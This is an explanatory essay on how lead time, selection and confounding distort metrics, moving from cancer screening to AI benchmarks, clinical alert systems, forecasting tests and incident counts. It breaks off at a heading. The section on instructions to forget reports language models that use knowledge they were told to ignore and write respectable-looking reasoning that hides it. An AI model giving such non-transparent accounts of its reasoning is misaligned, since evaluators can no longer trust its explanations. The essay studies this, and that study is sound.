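# Confounding from lead time and selection in AI evaluation metrics

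## How a metric can show an effect that did not happen

Developers, governments and independent researchers test AI systems to find out what they can do and whether an *intervention*, such as a new training method, safeguard, tool or policy, has made them more capable or safer. A metric is the number compared before and after the intervention, or with and without it. It can improve even if the intervention did nothing, or stay the same even if the intervention worked. Much of the vocabulary for these problems comes from medicine, where people have had surgery for cancers that would never have troubled them. Epidemiologists have studied the causes for decades, under names such as confounding, selection bias and lead-time bias.

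### What an effect is

The effect of an intervention is the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome the same cases would have had without it. Only one of these outcomes ever occurs. A company that releases a chatbot with a safeguard can't also observe the same users in the same week without the safeguard. Software is a partial exception, since a tester can run two copies of a model on the same questions, but most claims about interventions extend beyond the test questions. The investigator therefore needs a substitute for the missing outcome, usually a comparison group or an earlier period, and the substitute may be a poor match.

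The difference that the investigator observes then has four parts:

observed difference = effect + error from unlike groups + error from selective inclusion + error from changed measurement

The error from unlike groups is the amount by which the two groups would have differed if neither had received the intervention. When the counted cases differ from the group they came from, the error from selective inclusion is that gap in the intervention group minus the gap in the comparison group. Measurement error is likewise the gap between recorded and true values in the intervention group minus that gap in the comparison group. A fault that affects both groups equally cancels out. For example, a thermometer that reads two degrees too high still gives the correct difference between two rooms if the same thermometer is used in both.

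In a hypothetical case, a company adds a filter to the paid version of its chatbot but not to the free version, and the filter has no effect. Paying customers ask tamer questions, so even without the filter they would have received a harmful answer in 6% of conversations, compared with 10% for free users. This difference between the groups accounts for four points. The paid version also lets customers delete conversations, and they tend to delete the bad ones. This selective inclusion lowers the rate in the log by another point, to 5%. The company then checks the paid version with newer grading software that misses a fifth of harmful answers, so the recorded rate is 4%. It compares this with the 10% for free users and reports that the filter cut harmful answers by 60%.

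Selection can also hide a real effect. If the company had given its riskiest customers a filter that halves the rate of bad conversations, their rate would have fallen from 20% to 10%. But customers without the filter also had a 10% rate, so the company would have seen no difference between the groups and might have scrapped the filter.

The company sees one number, and nothing in that number reveals how much of it belongs to each part. More data of the same kind would not help either. Chance adds an error of its own in any finite sample, and that error shrinks as the sample grows, whereas the other three keep their size. (Chance does further damage when people pick cases by their scores. The best observed score among many tends to exceed the winner's true performance, which is the winner's curse, and cases chosen for an extreme result tend to be less extreme when measured again, which is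 regression to the mean.)

### Common causes and common consequences

A confounder is something that influences both the outcome and who or what receives the intervention. *Methodologic Issues in the Evaluation of Early Detection Programs* (2003), a chapter in a cancer textbook, gives a standard medical example. People who choose to get tested for cancer may also smoke less, eat better and follow their doctors' advice more closely, all of which could affect their survival whether or not the test is useful.

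Suppose that 2% of careful people and 6% of careless people die of a certain disease within ten years, and that a test for the disease saves nobody. Of 1,000 people who take the test, 800 are careful; of 1,000 who do not, 200 are. Among the tested, 16 careful and 12 careless people die, 28 in all. Among the untested, 4 careful and 48 careless people die, 52 in all. The useless test therefore appears to cut deaths by nearly half. In this example, comparing careful people only with careful people, and careless with careless, removes the difference, because each group's death rate is the same with or without the test.

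Selection bias in its purest form reverses this structure. It arises when the investigator looks only at cases that share a common *consequence*, something that both the intervention and the outcome influence. Imagine 400 AI models, of which half have had extra safety training and half score high on a reasoning test, with no connection between the two, so that each of the four combinations contains 100 models. A website lists the 300 models that have had the training, score high, or both. Among the listed models with safety training, 100 of 200 score high. Among the listed models without it, all 100 do, because those models are listed only if they score high. A reader of the website would conclude that safety training harms reasoning, but in the full set of 400, half the models score high with or without the training.

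Analyzing groups separately corrects for a confounder, but it can also cause selection bias. It removes a bias when applied to careful and careless people but creates one when applied to listed models. The two tables of figures may look the same, and an analyst can tell which situation applies only by knowing how the cases came to be in the data. Adjusting for every available variable is therefore a bad policy.

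### Starting the clock earlier

Cancer screening tests people who have no symptoms, in the hope that earlier treatment works better. Advertisements and news reports often describe the results using five-year survival. Bodemer and Gaissmaier, in *Risk Communication in Health*, define this as the number of people still alive five years after diagnosis, divided by the number of people diagnosed. Both numbers depend on diagnosis, and screening changes who is diagnosed and when.

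Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues (2012), in *Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?*, give a simple example of how earlier diagnosis can raise survival rates without extending anyone's life. A group of patients are diagnosed with cancer at 67, after they develop symptoms, and die at 70. Their five-year survival rate is 0%. If screening had found the same cancer in these patients at 60 and they had still died at 70, their five-year survival rate would have been 100%.

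The seven years between 60 and 67 are the lead time: the interval between the early detection and the later point at which symptoms would have led to a diagnosis. Lead-time bias is an apparent gain in time that arises only because the clock started earlier. In terms of the four parts above it is a fault of measurement, since "survival" runs from a different starting point in the two groups. The arithmetic is short. Survival time is age at death minus age at diagnosis, so

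gain in survival time = years of life gained + lead time

In the example, the entire seven-year gain in survival time is lead time. If early treatment had postponed death to 71, survival time would have risen by eight years, seven of them still lead time. This does not imply that early detection is useless. A seven-year gain could be seven years of lead time with no benefit, or six years of lead time and one year of benefit, and survival figures alone cannot distinguish these cases.

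The five-year cut-off makes the problem worse. If the test had found the cancer at 66, the patients would have lived four years after diagnosis, and five-year survival would have stayed at 0%. Five-year survival would have been 100% if the test had found the cancer at 64, because the patients would then have lived six years after diagnosis. Any metric that counts successes by a time threshold has this weakness, since a shift in the starting date can move cases across the threshold.

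An investigator who knew the lead time could subtract it from the survival time, and Catalog of Bias' *Lead time bias* illustrates this correction with a hypothetical survival curve that drops once the extra time is removed. But nobody observes a particular patient's lead time, because once doctors have found and treated the cancer, they can't see when symptoms would have appeared without that early treatment. The correction therefore depends on a model of how the disease would have progressed.

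"Lead-time bias" is an established term in medical screening but not in research on AI benchmarks. Applying it to benchmarks is an analogy, which holds only when a metric measures the time from a detection, alert or forecast to a later event.

### Counting different cases

Screening also changes who gets a diagnosis, through an effect called length bias. Some cancers grow fast and cause symptoms soon after they become detectable, while others grow slowly for years before they do. Donald Berry, a biostatistician quoted in the National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers*, explains that a test disproportionately finds the slow ones because the period in which it could find them (the *sojourn time*) is longer.

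Suppose that 100 fast and 100 slow cancers become detectable every year, and that the fast ones stay detectable without symptoms for one year and the slow ones for four. On any given day, about 100 fast and 400 slow cancers are then detectable, so a test finds four slow cancers for every fast one, although the two kinds arise in equal numbers. If 20% of patients with fast cancers and 80% of those with slow cancers survive for five years, regardless of detection or treatment, five-year survival is 50% among all patients and 68% among those whose cancer the test finds. The 18-point difference comes entirely from the mix of cases and would remain even after a perfect correction for lead time.

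Overdiagnosis, the extreme case of length bias, is the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms or death. It differs from a false alarm because the patient does have cancer, but the diagnosis has no bearing on how long they live. Suppose 1,000 people are diagnosed because of symptoms and 440 are alive five years later, a survival rate of 44%. If testing also finds 2,000 people with harmless cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected, all of whom are alive after five years, the survival rate rises to 2,440 out of 3,000, or 81%, but the number of deaths is still 560.

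These figures are close to a well-known pair from a 2007 advertisement for Rudy Giuliani's presidential campaign. Giuliani, the former mayor of New York, put his chance of surviving prostate cancer at 82% in the United States and only 44% in England. But the death rate from prostate cancer was about the same in the two countries (Gigerenzer, 2013). The arithmetic shows that overdiagnosis could account for the whole gap in survival, but it may not, since lead time pushes in the same direction.

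How much inflation should one expect in practice? If a share *f* of the diagnosed cases is harmless, and a share *s* of the rest survives for five years, the recorded survival is

(1 − *f*) × *s* + *f*

Two in three cases in the example above are harmless, which is a fairly high share. The National Cancer Institute cites estimates that 19% of breast cancers found by screening and 20% to 50% of prostate cancers are harmless. If *s* is 44%, recorded survival rises to 55% when 20% of cases are harmless and to 72% when 50% are. Estimates for thyroid cancer are higher. *Deceptive Measures of "Success" in Early Cancer Detection* (2024), a review article, reports overdiagnosis estimates of 90% in South Korea and 70% to 80% in the United States.

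Unlike lead time, overdiagnosis leaves a lasting excess of diagnoses in the screened group, because some of the cases would otherwise never have surfaced. If a test merely brings diagnoses forward, the screened group shows more cancers at first, but the unscreened group catches up as symptoms appear. In the Mayo Lung Project, a trial of the 1970s and 1980s, investigators assigned smokers to screening or no screening. Bodemer and Gaissmaier report that doctors found 206 lung tumours in the screened group and 160 in the unscreened group, while mortality was the same in both. By a follow-up in 1999, the totals were 585 and 500, so the unscreened group had still not caught up. Bodemer and Gaissmaier offer overdiagnosis as one interpretation, and it is hard to think of a better one, since the groups were formed by assignment and should have been equally prone to the disease.

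The same mechanism distorts the share of cancers found at an early stage, a metric that looks more robust. If doctors used to find 100 early and 100 late cancers a year and a new test adds 200 harmless early ones, the early share rises from 50% to 75%, although the number of late cancers has not changed. Wegwarth and colleagues say that even a test that increased mortality could raise the number of early cancers found. The review of deceptive measures therefore recommends counting the absolute number of late-stage cases.

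### Why trials count deaths among everyone invited

The mortality rate avoids both problems because it is the number of people who die of the disease in a given period, divided by everyone in the study population, whether or not they have a diagnosis. Earlier diagnosis does not by itself change the number of deaths. Diagnosing a thousand more harmless cases does not change it either, and those people were already in the denominator.

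Changing the denominator does not correct for differences between careful and careless people, so the trials also rely on random assignment. Investigators randomly choose whom to invite to screening, then compare deaths among everyone invited with deaths among everyone not invited. They count invited people who never went, even though screening cannot have helped them. Excluding these people would bring the confounder back, because those who attend are self-selected and investigators cannot identify their counterparts in the uninvited group.

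*Methodologic Issues in the Evaluation of Early Detection Programs* notes that a trial that keeps everyone in the analysis measures the effect of an *invitation* to screening, and that refusals in the invited group and private screening in the other both alter the result. If 10 in 1,000 uninvited people die of the disease, 60% of those invited attend, and screening halves the risk of those who attend, then 7 in 1,000 invited people die, assuming attenders and refusers started with equal risk. The trial shows a 30% reduction, although screening reduced deaths by 50% among those who attended. Most investigators prefer this cautious estimate, which answers a slightly different question, to a larger one that may be an artefact.

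Real effects measured in this way tend to look small beside a survival rate that goes from 0% to 100% without saving anyone. In the National Lung Screening Trial, 1.7% of heavy smokers who had chest X-rays died of lung cancer over about seven years, compared with 1.3% of those who had CT scans. The National Cancer Institute rightly counts this difference of 0.4 percentage points as a success. Earlier trials had found that chest X-rays do not reduce lung cancer deaths, so the X-ray group can stand in for people who were not screened.

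Even trained doctors can mistake better survival rates for evidence that a screening test saves lives. Wegwarth and colleagues gave 412 American primary care physicians descriptions of two hypothetical screening tests, both based on prostate cancer data but without naming the disease. One test raised five-year survival from 68% to 99%. The other reduced deaths from 2 to 1.6 in 1,000. Of the physicians, 69% said they would definitely recommend the first test and 23% the second, although only the second description contained any evidence that the test saves lives. When asked directly what proves that a screening test saves lives, 76% accepted better survival and 81% accepted lower mortality. These were questionnaire answers, and the same doctors may be warier with real patients.

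Rising survival does not reliably indicate falling mortality. Bodemer and Gaissmaier describe a comparison of 20 types of tumour between the early 1950s and the early 1990s. Five-year survival rose for every type, by between 3 and 50 percentage points, while changes in mortality ranged from a fall of 80% to a rise of 259%. The two sets of changes were uncorrelated, so a reader who knew only the change in survival could not have told whether deaths had risen or fallen. The comparison does not show that four decades of treatment achieved nothing, because mortality in a whole country also rises when a disease becomes more common, and a forty-year trend has no comparison group to reveal that.

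When a treatment works, mortality data can show the effect quickly. *Deceptive Measures of "Success" in Early Cancer Detection* tracks melanoma in Australia from 1982, over a period when diagnoses doubled and deaths rose by roughly 30%. From 2014, deaths fell by 38% within three years, while diagnoses kept rising. The review attributes the fall to new drugs. This is an inference from timing, but the steepness of the drop makes it plausible.

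Mortality can also be mismeasured, because someone has to decide what each person died of. The textbook chapter describes two errors. In *sticky diagnosis*, doctors wrongly attribute deaths to the cancer being screened for, which makes screening look worse than it is. In *slippery linkage*, they attribute deaths caused by the cancer, its treatment or the screening itself to something else, which makes screening look better than it is. Researchers guard against both errors by having reviewers judge the cause of death without knowing which trial group the person was in.

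Some researchers would count deaths from any cause, which avoids having to judge what each patient died of. They have a point, because a cancer-specific count may miss a patient who dies of heart failure after chemotherapy. But any one cancer causes a small fraction of all deaths, so an effect on those deaths is hard to detect in the total. According to the textbook chapter, such a trial would need more than a million people in each group. The two sides disagree mainly about how many deaths the treatments cause. The cancer-specific count loses little unless these deaths are common, in which case it leaves out the harm that should decide the question.

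### The measures used for AI systems

Testers of AI systems work with measures that have the same anatomy: cases that someone chose, a rule for counting them, and a comparison.

A *benchmark score* is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right, or its average mark on them. The intervention is usually a change to the model, such as a new training method, and the claim is that the model has become better at that kind of task in general, not only at the tasks in the set.

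Every score depends on a *harness*, the software around the model in a test. It includes the prompts, the tools the model may use, the number of retries, the limits on time and length, and the code that extracts an answer from the output. A change of harness is the intervention when a developer wants to know how much a search tool helps, but in a comparison of two models it changes how they are measured and can create a difference in scores that doesn't come from the models.

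The *attack success rate* is the share of adversarial attempts that a grader judges to have produced the forbidden behaviour. These attempts are typically prompts written to extract forbidden output. The intervention is a safeguard, such as refusal training or a filter placed in front of the model. The rate can fall because the safeguard works, because the attempts have become weaker, or because the grader has become more lenient.

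A *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself works on them. A change in this measure seldom results from a single intervention, because people mostly use it to compare successive models, and a developer may have changed the training data, model size, training methods and tools between releases.

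## Lead time in warning systems and forecasting tests

Many hospitals run software that scans patients' records and raises an alert when someone seems likely to deteriorate. The makers report how often the alerts are right and how many hours before the deterioration they come. Lead time is therefore a main result for these systems, whereas in cancer screening it is a hidden distortion in the survival figures. But an early alert is of little use if the doctors have already noticed the problem.

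### Warning before the event and warning before the staff

Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, split the reported lead time into two parts:

event − alert = (recognition − alert) + (event − recognition)

Suppose a patient goes into septic shock, a collapse of the circulation caused by infection, at hour 20 of a hospital stay. A doctor suspected an infection and ordered tests at hour 12, and the software raised its alert at hour 13. The software gave 20 − 13 = 7 hours' warning of the shock, but its lead over the doctor was 12 − 13 = −1 hour, meaning the alert came an hour after the doctor suspected an infection. The staff would have had the 8 hours from suspicion to shock without any software. Calling this lead-time bias stretches the term slightly, because the bias in screening comes from starting the clock too early, while here it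 comes from stopping the clock too late.

Even a perfectly accurate model can have a misleading lead time. Yang and colleagues construct a case in which doctors order a test at hour 1 for every patient who will develop a disease and for nobody else. A model raises an alert at hour 2 for every patient with such an order. Its accuracy is perfect, and because the disease may appear days later, its reported lead time can be arbitrarily long, even though the doctors suspected the disease an hour before each alert.

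The reported warning time also depends on when the event is recorded. If a clerk in the example enters the shock at hour 24, the reported warning grows from 7 hours to 11, even though the patient, doctor and software behaved exactly as before. Slow record-keeping at a hospital therefore makes its warning system look better.

A system that alerts too readily can also achieve long lead times, since an alarm at admission for every patient would precede every later event. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, logged the predictions of BEACON, a system that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure, for 212 patients in intensive care in Bern. Of all its alarms, 16.5% came within the first hour after admission, when doctors were paying close attention anyway. Alarms in that hour were about as frequent for patients who stayed stable as for those who later went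 into organ failure, and the team stopped passing these early alarms on to doctors. A report of lead time should therefore always include the number of false alerts per patient-day.

### How a model reads the staff's suspicion

A model can predict deterioration accurately but only after staff already suspect it, because hospital records contain the staff's judgement as well as the patient's condition. A doctor who is worried about a patient may order a lactate test, which can reveal failing circulation. The order enters the record immediately, before there is any result. A model trained to predict deterioration learns that patients with such orders tend to deteriorate, so it can use the order alone.

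Yang and colleagues give a formula for the gap in testing between patients who will deteriorate and those who will not, assuming that a patient's condition affects test orders only through the doctor's worry. The gap is the product of two differences: how much more often doctors worry about the patients who will deteriorate, and how much more often they test the patients they worry about. If doctors worry about 80% of the patients who will deteriorate and 10% of the others, and test 90% of those they worry about and 20% of the rest, then 76% of the deteriorating patients get a test and 27% of the others do, a gap of 49 points (0.7 × 0.7). If the ward tests everyone at six each morning, the gap is zero and a test order carries no information about who will deteriorate.

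An audit for information from the future would find nothing wrong, because the order was in the record when the model used it. But if a hospital buys the model to spot patients nobody is worried about yet, those patients will have no such order in their records. The care team's activity can be a strong signal. Yang and colleagues cite work by Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) on about 42.9 million hospitalizations, in which models that used only administrative data and the care team's activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, came close to the published results of models that used the full record.

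In the Bern records, the predicted risk was lower when staff had not tested a patient recently. Noori and colleagues looked at patients who went into circulatory failure within the next eight hours, for whom the predicted risk should have been high. It averaged 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could easily have taken the falling score as a sign that the patient was improving. The developers had looked for this effect before deployment and found only a minor one, but they had left out time points with missing blood pressure or lactate measurements, which is where the effect arises.

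The accuracy of such a model also depends on the clinicians around it. In a constructed example from Yang and colleagues, a model learns from the orders of two equally large groups of clinicians, one whose suspicions are right 90% of the time and one whose suspicions are right 60% of the time. The model follows the orders, so it is right for 90% of the first group's patients and 60% of the second's, even if the patients are equally ill. It would therefore help least in hospitals where clinicians are most often wrong, which need the help most.

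### The Epic Sepsis Model before and after recognition

Epic, an American supplier of hospital record systems, sells a widely used model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Evaluators usually score such models by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5. Yang and colleagues note that Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for an early version, while Wong and colleagues (2021) found 0.63 in 38,455 hospitalizations.

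Kamran and colleagues (2024) then tested an earlier cutoff for counting predictions. The early model scored 0.62 when they counted all predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they dropped every prediction made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment, it scored 0.47, slightly worse than chance. This suggests the model was not useful for alerting doctors to cases they had missed.

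The updated version does much better. Wong and colleagues (2026) measured AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across sites when they included predictions up to the time of sepsis, and 0.80 to 0.90 when they stopped at the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a blood culture, or at the time of sepsis for patients without an earlier order. So only some models have the fault of relying on the staff's suspicion, and buyers have to test each one for it.

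The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 does not measure how much the early model relied on information from the staff, because excluding the later predictions also changes which patients and moments are counted. Patients are probably harder to tell apart early in an illness.

### Finding the moment of recognition

Nobody records when a doctor starts to worry, so evaluators need a proxy, and the choice of proxy can decide the result. In the example above, suppose a nurse wrote down a concern at hour 11, the doctor ordered tests at hour 12, and the first antibiotic followed at hour 15. The alert at hour 13 is then two hours late measured against the note, one hour late against the test order, and two hours early against the antibiotic. Diagnostic codes make the software look best, since staff may enter them days afterwards. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing the proxy in advance and repeating the analysis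 with plausible alternatives. Evaluators also need to handle routine tests separately, because an order that every patient gets doesn't indicate suspicion.

An alert that precedes every proxy may still be a lucky guess, raised before there was anything to notice. Showing that software recognized a decline before the staff did also requires knowing when the decline became recognizable. Yang and colleagues propose that independent reviewers read the record in time order, seeing only what was available at each step and not knowing the software's output or what happened next. Suppose the reviewers see nothing wrong at hour 6 and a clear decline at hour 9, and the staff recognize it at hour 12. An alert at hour 10 would count as early recognition. An alert at hour 5 would be a prediction, which may be useful but is a different claim, and an alert at hour 8 could be either. This review takes a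 lot of work, and a hospital that only wants to forecast outcomes doesn't need it.

### Alerts that prevent the event they predict

Warning systems can also look worse than they are. If an alert leads a doctor to give treatment that prevents the predicted event, the alert counts as a false alarm.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, a system flags 100. Without extra treatment, 60 of the flagged patients and 30 of the others would deteriorate, so 60% of alerts would be correct and the system would catch 60 of 90 cases, or 67%. If doctors treat every flagged patient and prevent 45 of the 60 events, 15 events remain among the flagged patients and 30 among the others. Only 15% of alerts then appear correct, and the system seems to catch 33% of cases. A more effective treatment would make these figures look even worse, and a hospital might switch off software that was saving lives.

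Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, describe this problem for TREWS, a sepsis warning system whose alerts made clinicians order antibiotics sooner and more often. The Bern data are weaker evidence of the same problem. Noori and colleagues found that staff ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen control periods, but they note that the patient's decline could have caused both the alarm and the test. If the alarms did prompt the tests, they also gave the model new data of the kind that had been raising its scores.

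Feng and colleagues show that error rates and AUROCs are biased when the system is scored only on patients who received no extra treatment, even though the alert did not change those patients' outcomes. Doctors treat the patients with high scores, so the untreated patients mostly have low ones, and the mix shifts as doctors come to trust or distrust the software. Weighting each untreated patient by the inverse of the probability of going untreated could correct the bias in principle, but it requires knowing how doctors decide whom to treat, which keeps changing.

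Their alternative is to monitor the event rate among untreated patients with the same score, which is valid under either of two conditions. The first is that, at a given score, doctors' treatment choices are unrelated to which patients would deteriorate without treatment. This is a strong assumption, because doctors have information that the software lacks. The second condition allows untreated patients to be healthier than others with the same score, as long as the gap stays constant. Suppose 60% of all patients with a certain score would deteriorate if untreated, but only 40% of those whom doctors leave untreated do, a gap of 20 points. If the rate among the untreated later falls from 40% to 30%, the rate for all patients without treatment must have fallen from 60% to 50%. But doctors' growing trust in the software could change the gap, and if they treat nearly everyone with a high score,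 too few untreated patients remain to detect a change.

Yang and colleagues suggest logging the system's alerts for a while without showing them to anyone. This is cleaner because the alerts don't alter the outcomes, but it can't show whether visible alerts would have helped the patients.

### Forecasting over a shorter interval

Lead time distorts forecasting tests in a different way. In these tests, evaluators ask a language model for the probability of an event, such as a ceasefire by a certain date, and compare its answer with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

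A model without a search tool has no information about events after its *training cutoff*, the date at which its training text ends. Its forecast interval runs from that date to the date the question resolves. Suppose two equally skilled models each have a Brier score of 0.10 on questions two months ahead and 0.20 on questions seven months ahead. One has a training cutoff in January and the other in June, and both answer questions that resolve in August. The older model scores 0.20 and the newer one 0.10, so the error appears to have halved even though the models are equally skilled. The shorter lead time makes the newer model look better, whereas in screening a longer lead time makes the test look better.

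If the same questions had resolved in May, the newer model's training text might have contained the answers. This is temporal leakage, a problem related to benchmark contamination. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, distinguish it from recency, the advantage of a short interval. Recency gives a model legitimate knowledge, like what a human forecaster gets from yesterday's newspaper. A model with this advantage is still forecasting rather than recalling the outcome, but the advantage confounds comparisons of skill.

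A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its cutoff, and treats better scores on the earlier questions as a sign that the model has seen the answers. Zhang and Stadie ran a similar comparison on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff, so that no answer could have leaked. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of these questions than on the later half, relative to human crowd forecasts, by as much as 0.061 on the Brier scale. If the documented cutoffs are right, recency alone produced the pattern that auditors interpret as leakage.

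For questions that resolved before the cutoff, the measured error is the error the model would have made without leakage, minus the reduction from leakage. The test measures only this difference, so adding more questions would not separate the two. A measured Brier score of 0.15 could mean that the model would have scored 0.15 anyway, or that it would have scored 0.40 and leakage lowered the score by 0.25. Zhang and Stadie prove that, based on scores alone, the error without leakage could be anything from the measured error to the largest error the scale allows.

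### How outcomes leak

A model needs only a faint memory of the outcome to gain a lot. Suppose it would honestly give 40% to an event that did happen, for an error of 0.36. If a trace of the answer moves it halfway to certainty, to 70%, the error drops to 0.09. Half the movement has removed three quarters of the error. In general, if leakage moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth,

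reduction in error = honest error × *w* × (2 − *w*)

The gain is largest for surprising events, where the honest error is large, provided that the training text covered them.

Zhang and Stadie tested this by planting leakage. They trained two copies of a model on 95 million tokens of text, which included invented news documents about 988 forecasting questions. The text was the same for both copies, except that the documents stated the outcomes for only one of them. Both copies therefore gained the same recency, but only one was trained on the answers. The copies scored alike on questions with no planted documents. On the other questions, the advantage of the copy trained on the answers rose steadily with the number of documents per question, reaching 0.063 with 64 documents. The formula fitted well except on the hardest questions, where it predicted too much leakage. The experiment added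 training to one existing model, so the size of the effect may differ in models that see the outcomes during their original training.

Answers can also leak through the choice of questions. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A forecaster tested on this question in 2025 can deduce that she did not, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the question could have been resolved before then only if she had died. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions used by Halawi and colleagues (2024) had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of those used by Tao and colleagues (2025) were trivial for a similar reason.

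### Why instructions to forget fail

Unseen questions are scarce because each new model has a later cutoff. Some researchers have therefore used old questions and told the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this approach with nine models and 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 had resolved before the models' earliest cutoff, and the rest after the latest. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023.

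Without the instruction, the models did far better on the old questions. The instruction closed 48% of that gap overall, with 91% closed for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because elections and wars take up much more of the training text. Human forecasters had found the two sets about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243 in the first two weeks after each question opened.

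The 52% probably overestimates leakage, because the old and new questions also differ in lead time. A model that obeyed perfectly would have been forecasting at most about 15 months ahead on the old questions and at least two years ahead on the new ones, so it should still have done somewhat worse on the new ones. The human scores do not correct for this difference, because the humans could follow the news until each question opened.

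Another comparison in the study avoids the problem. On questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204. DeepSeek's training text covered that quarter, while GPT-5.1's ended in September. Both models were given the same questions and the same pretended date, and they scored about equally on questions that neither model's training text could have covered. The extra months of text evidently helped DeepSeek despite the instruction, whether it had learned the outcomes or only the events leading up to them.

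Instructing a model to pretend that the date is earlier can change what it writes, but doesn't remove what it learned in training. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments from after the pretended date. Such open violations were rare, so reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to check whether it used later knowledge. In the three models trained specifically to reason, 98.8% of the written explanations contained no forbidden information, yet their gap between old and new questions was larger than that of the other six models (0.097 against 0.067). Li and colleagues suggest that this training teaches models to build respectable arguments for answers they already have. That may be right, but the evidence comes from only three models.

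### Correcting a forecasting score

The safest test uses questions that are still unresolved when the model answers. It rules out both remembered outcomes and deductions from the choice of questions, and Paleka and colleagues call it the gold standard, although the results can take months or years. When researchers must use resolved questions, Paleka and colleagues advise including only those for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test. They also advise treating a model's release date as the limit of its knowledge, because stated cutoffs are unreliable. GPT-4o has an official cutoff of October 2023, but when they told it that the cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. (It may have guessed, since the visit was already under discussion in October.)

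Using unresolved questions does not equalize the forecast interval, however, because a newer model's training data still ends closer to the event. One remedy is to let every model search for news up to the same date. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) did this for 300 questions that resolved between March and September 2026. It tested a model on a question only if the model's recorded training cutoff came before the search limit, which was the day before the question resolved. The training cutoffs still differed by up to two years, so newer models kept some advantage in background knowledge. The search limit also means that the scores measure forecasting one day ahead.

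A common date also depends on the search filter to keep out later information. Web pages can be updated without a change to their stated date, and Paleka and colleagues found that a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. Ma and colleagues ran four models with a date filter alone and again with a second filter that read each result and removed later information. Scores were 12.7 to 16.4 points higher, out of 100, with the date filter alone. All 27 model configurations in their main test scored within 11 points of each other, so the choice of filter mattered more than the choice of model. Not all of the difference between the filters is leakage, because the second filter also removed some legitimate material, such as published schedules.

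Where information dates cannot be made equal, evaluators can report scores separately by forecast interval. In the example of the January and June models, both would score 0.10 at two months and 0.20 at seven months, and the apparent progress would disappear. This comparison needs questions that resolve at different dates for the two models. Because those questions may differ in difficulty, there is reason to score each forecast against what a human crowd predicted at the time. Zhang and Stadie compared questions from the 120 days on either side of GPT-5.4's cutoff. The model seemed to do better on the earlier questions, by 0.048, but the difference disappeared once they balanced the forecast intervals.

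A leakage adjustment can sometimes repair old scores, but it requires a reference from outside the test. Zhang and Stadie offer two. The simpler one is to check for a sudden jump in error at the training cutoff. The effect of recency should fade gradually, while the model can remember outcomes only up to the cutoff, so a jump is evidence of leakage. This assumes that the cutoff is accurate and that nothing else changes abruptly there, and it measures leakage only near that date. Even then, the size of the jump can mislead. In the experiment with planted documents, the jump was 0.052, while the true average gain per question was 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model had also learned to answer "no" more often, which increased its error on later questions and widened the jump.

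The other reference is a second model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the suspect model's Brier score worsens from 0.12 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the clean model's worsens from 0.19 to 0.22 on the same questions. The clean model's increase of 0.03 is due to recency and difficulty, so the remaining 0.05 of the suspect model's 0.08 increase is due to leakage. The suspect model's adjusted score for the earlier questions is 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17. The two models need not be equally good, but they must benefit equally from recency, which is hard to verify. A weak clean model that makes little use of recent knowledge makes the suspect model appear to have leakage. When Zhang and Stadie used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the clean model for one of their targets, they estimated leakage of 0.055, whereas a better-matched clean model showed no significant leakage.

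With matched controls, they found no significant leakage in any of the five models they adjusted this way, although the simple before-and-after check had suggested it. The test for jumps flagged only GPT-5.5, whose advantage over archived live forecasts fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). That estimate rests on only 60 questions on one side of the date. The other models may still have leakage, because the tests could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.05 to 0.11, and the planted documents had needed 64 repetitions per question to produce an effect of 0.063.

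## Dates, lags and incident counts that depend on detection

Counts of AI incidents have risen quickly in recent years, and a reader may take the rise as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous or that safeguards are failing. But a count contains only the incidents that somebody noticed and reported:

reported incidents = true incidents × share detected

Suppose 100 incidents happen in one year, and a new safeguard reduces that to 60 the next. Journalists and researchers find 10% of the incidents in the first year and 30% in the second, because more people are looking. Reports rise from 10 to 18, an increase of 80%, while true incidents fall by 40%. Reports can also fall while incidents rise, if the press loses interest.

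Sometimes the intervention itself raises detection. A law that requires companies to report incidents will increase the count even if it also prevents some of them, and so will a monitoring tool that catches breaches that used to go unnoticed. Closer searching also tends to find milder cases, much as overdiagnosis adds harmless tumours to cancer statistics, so the average reported incident may look less serious.

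### How the databases count

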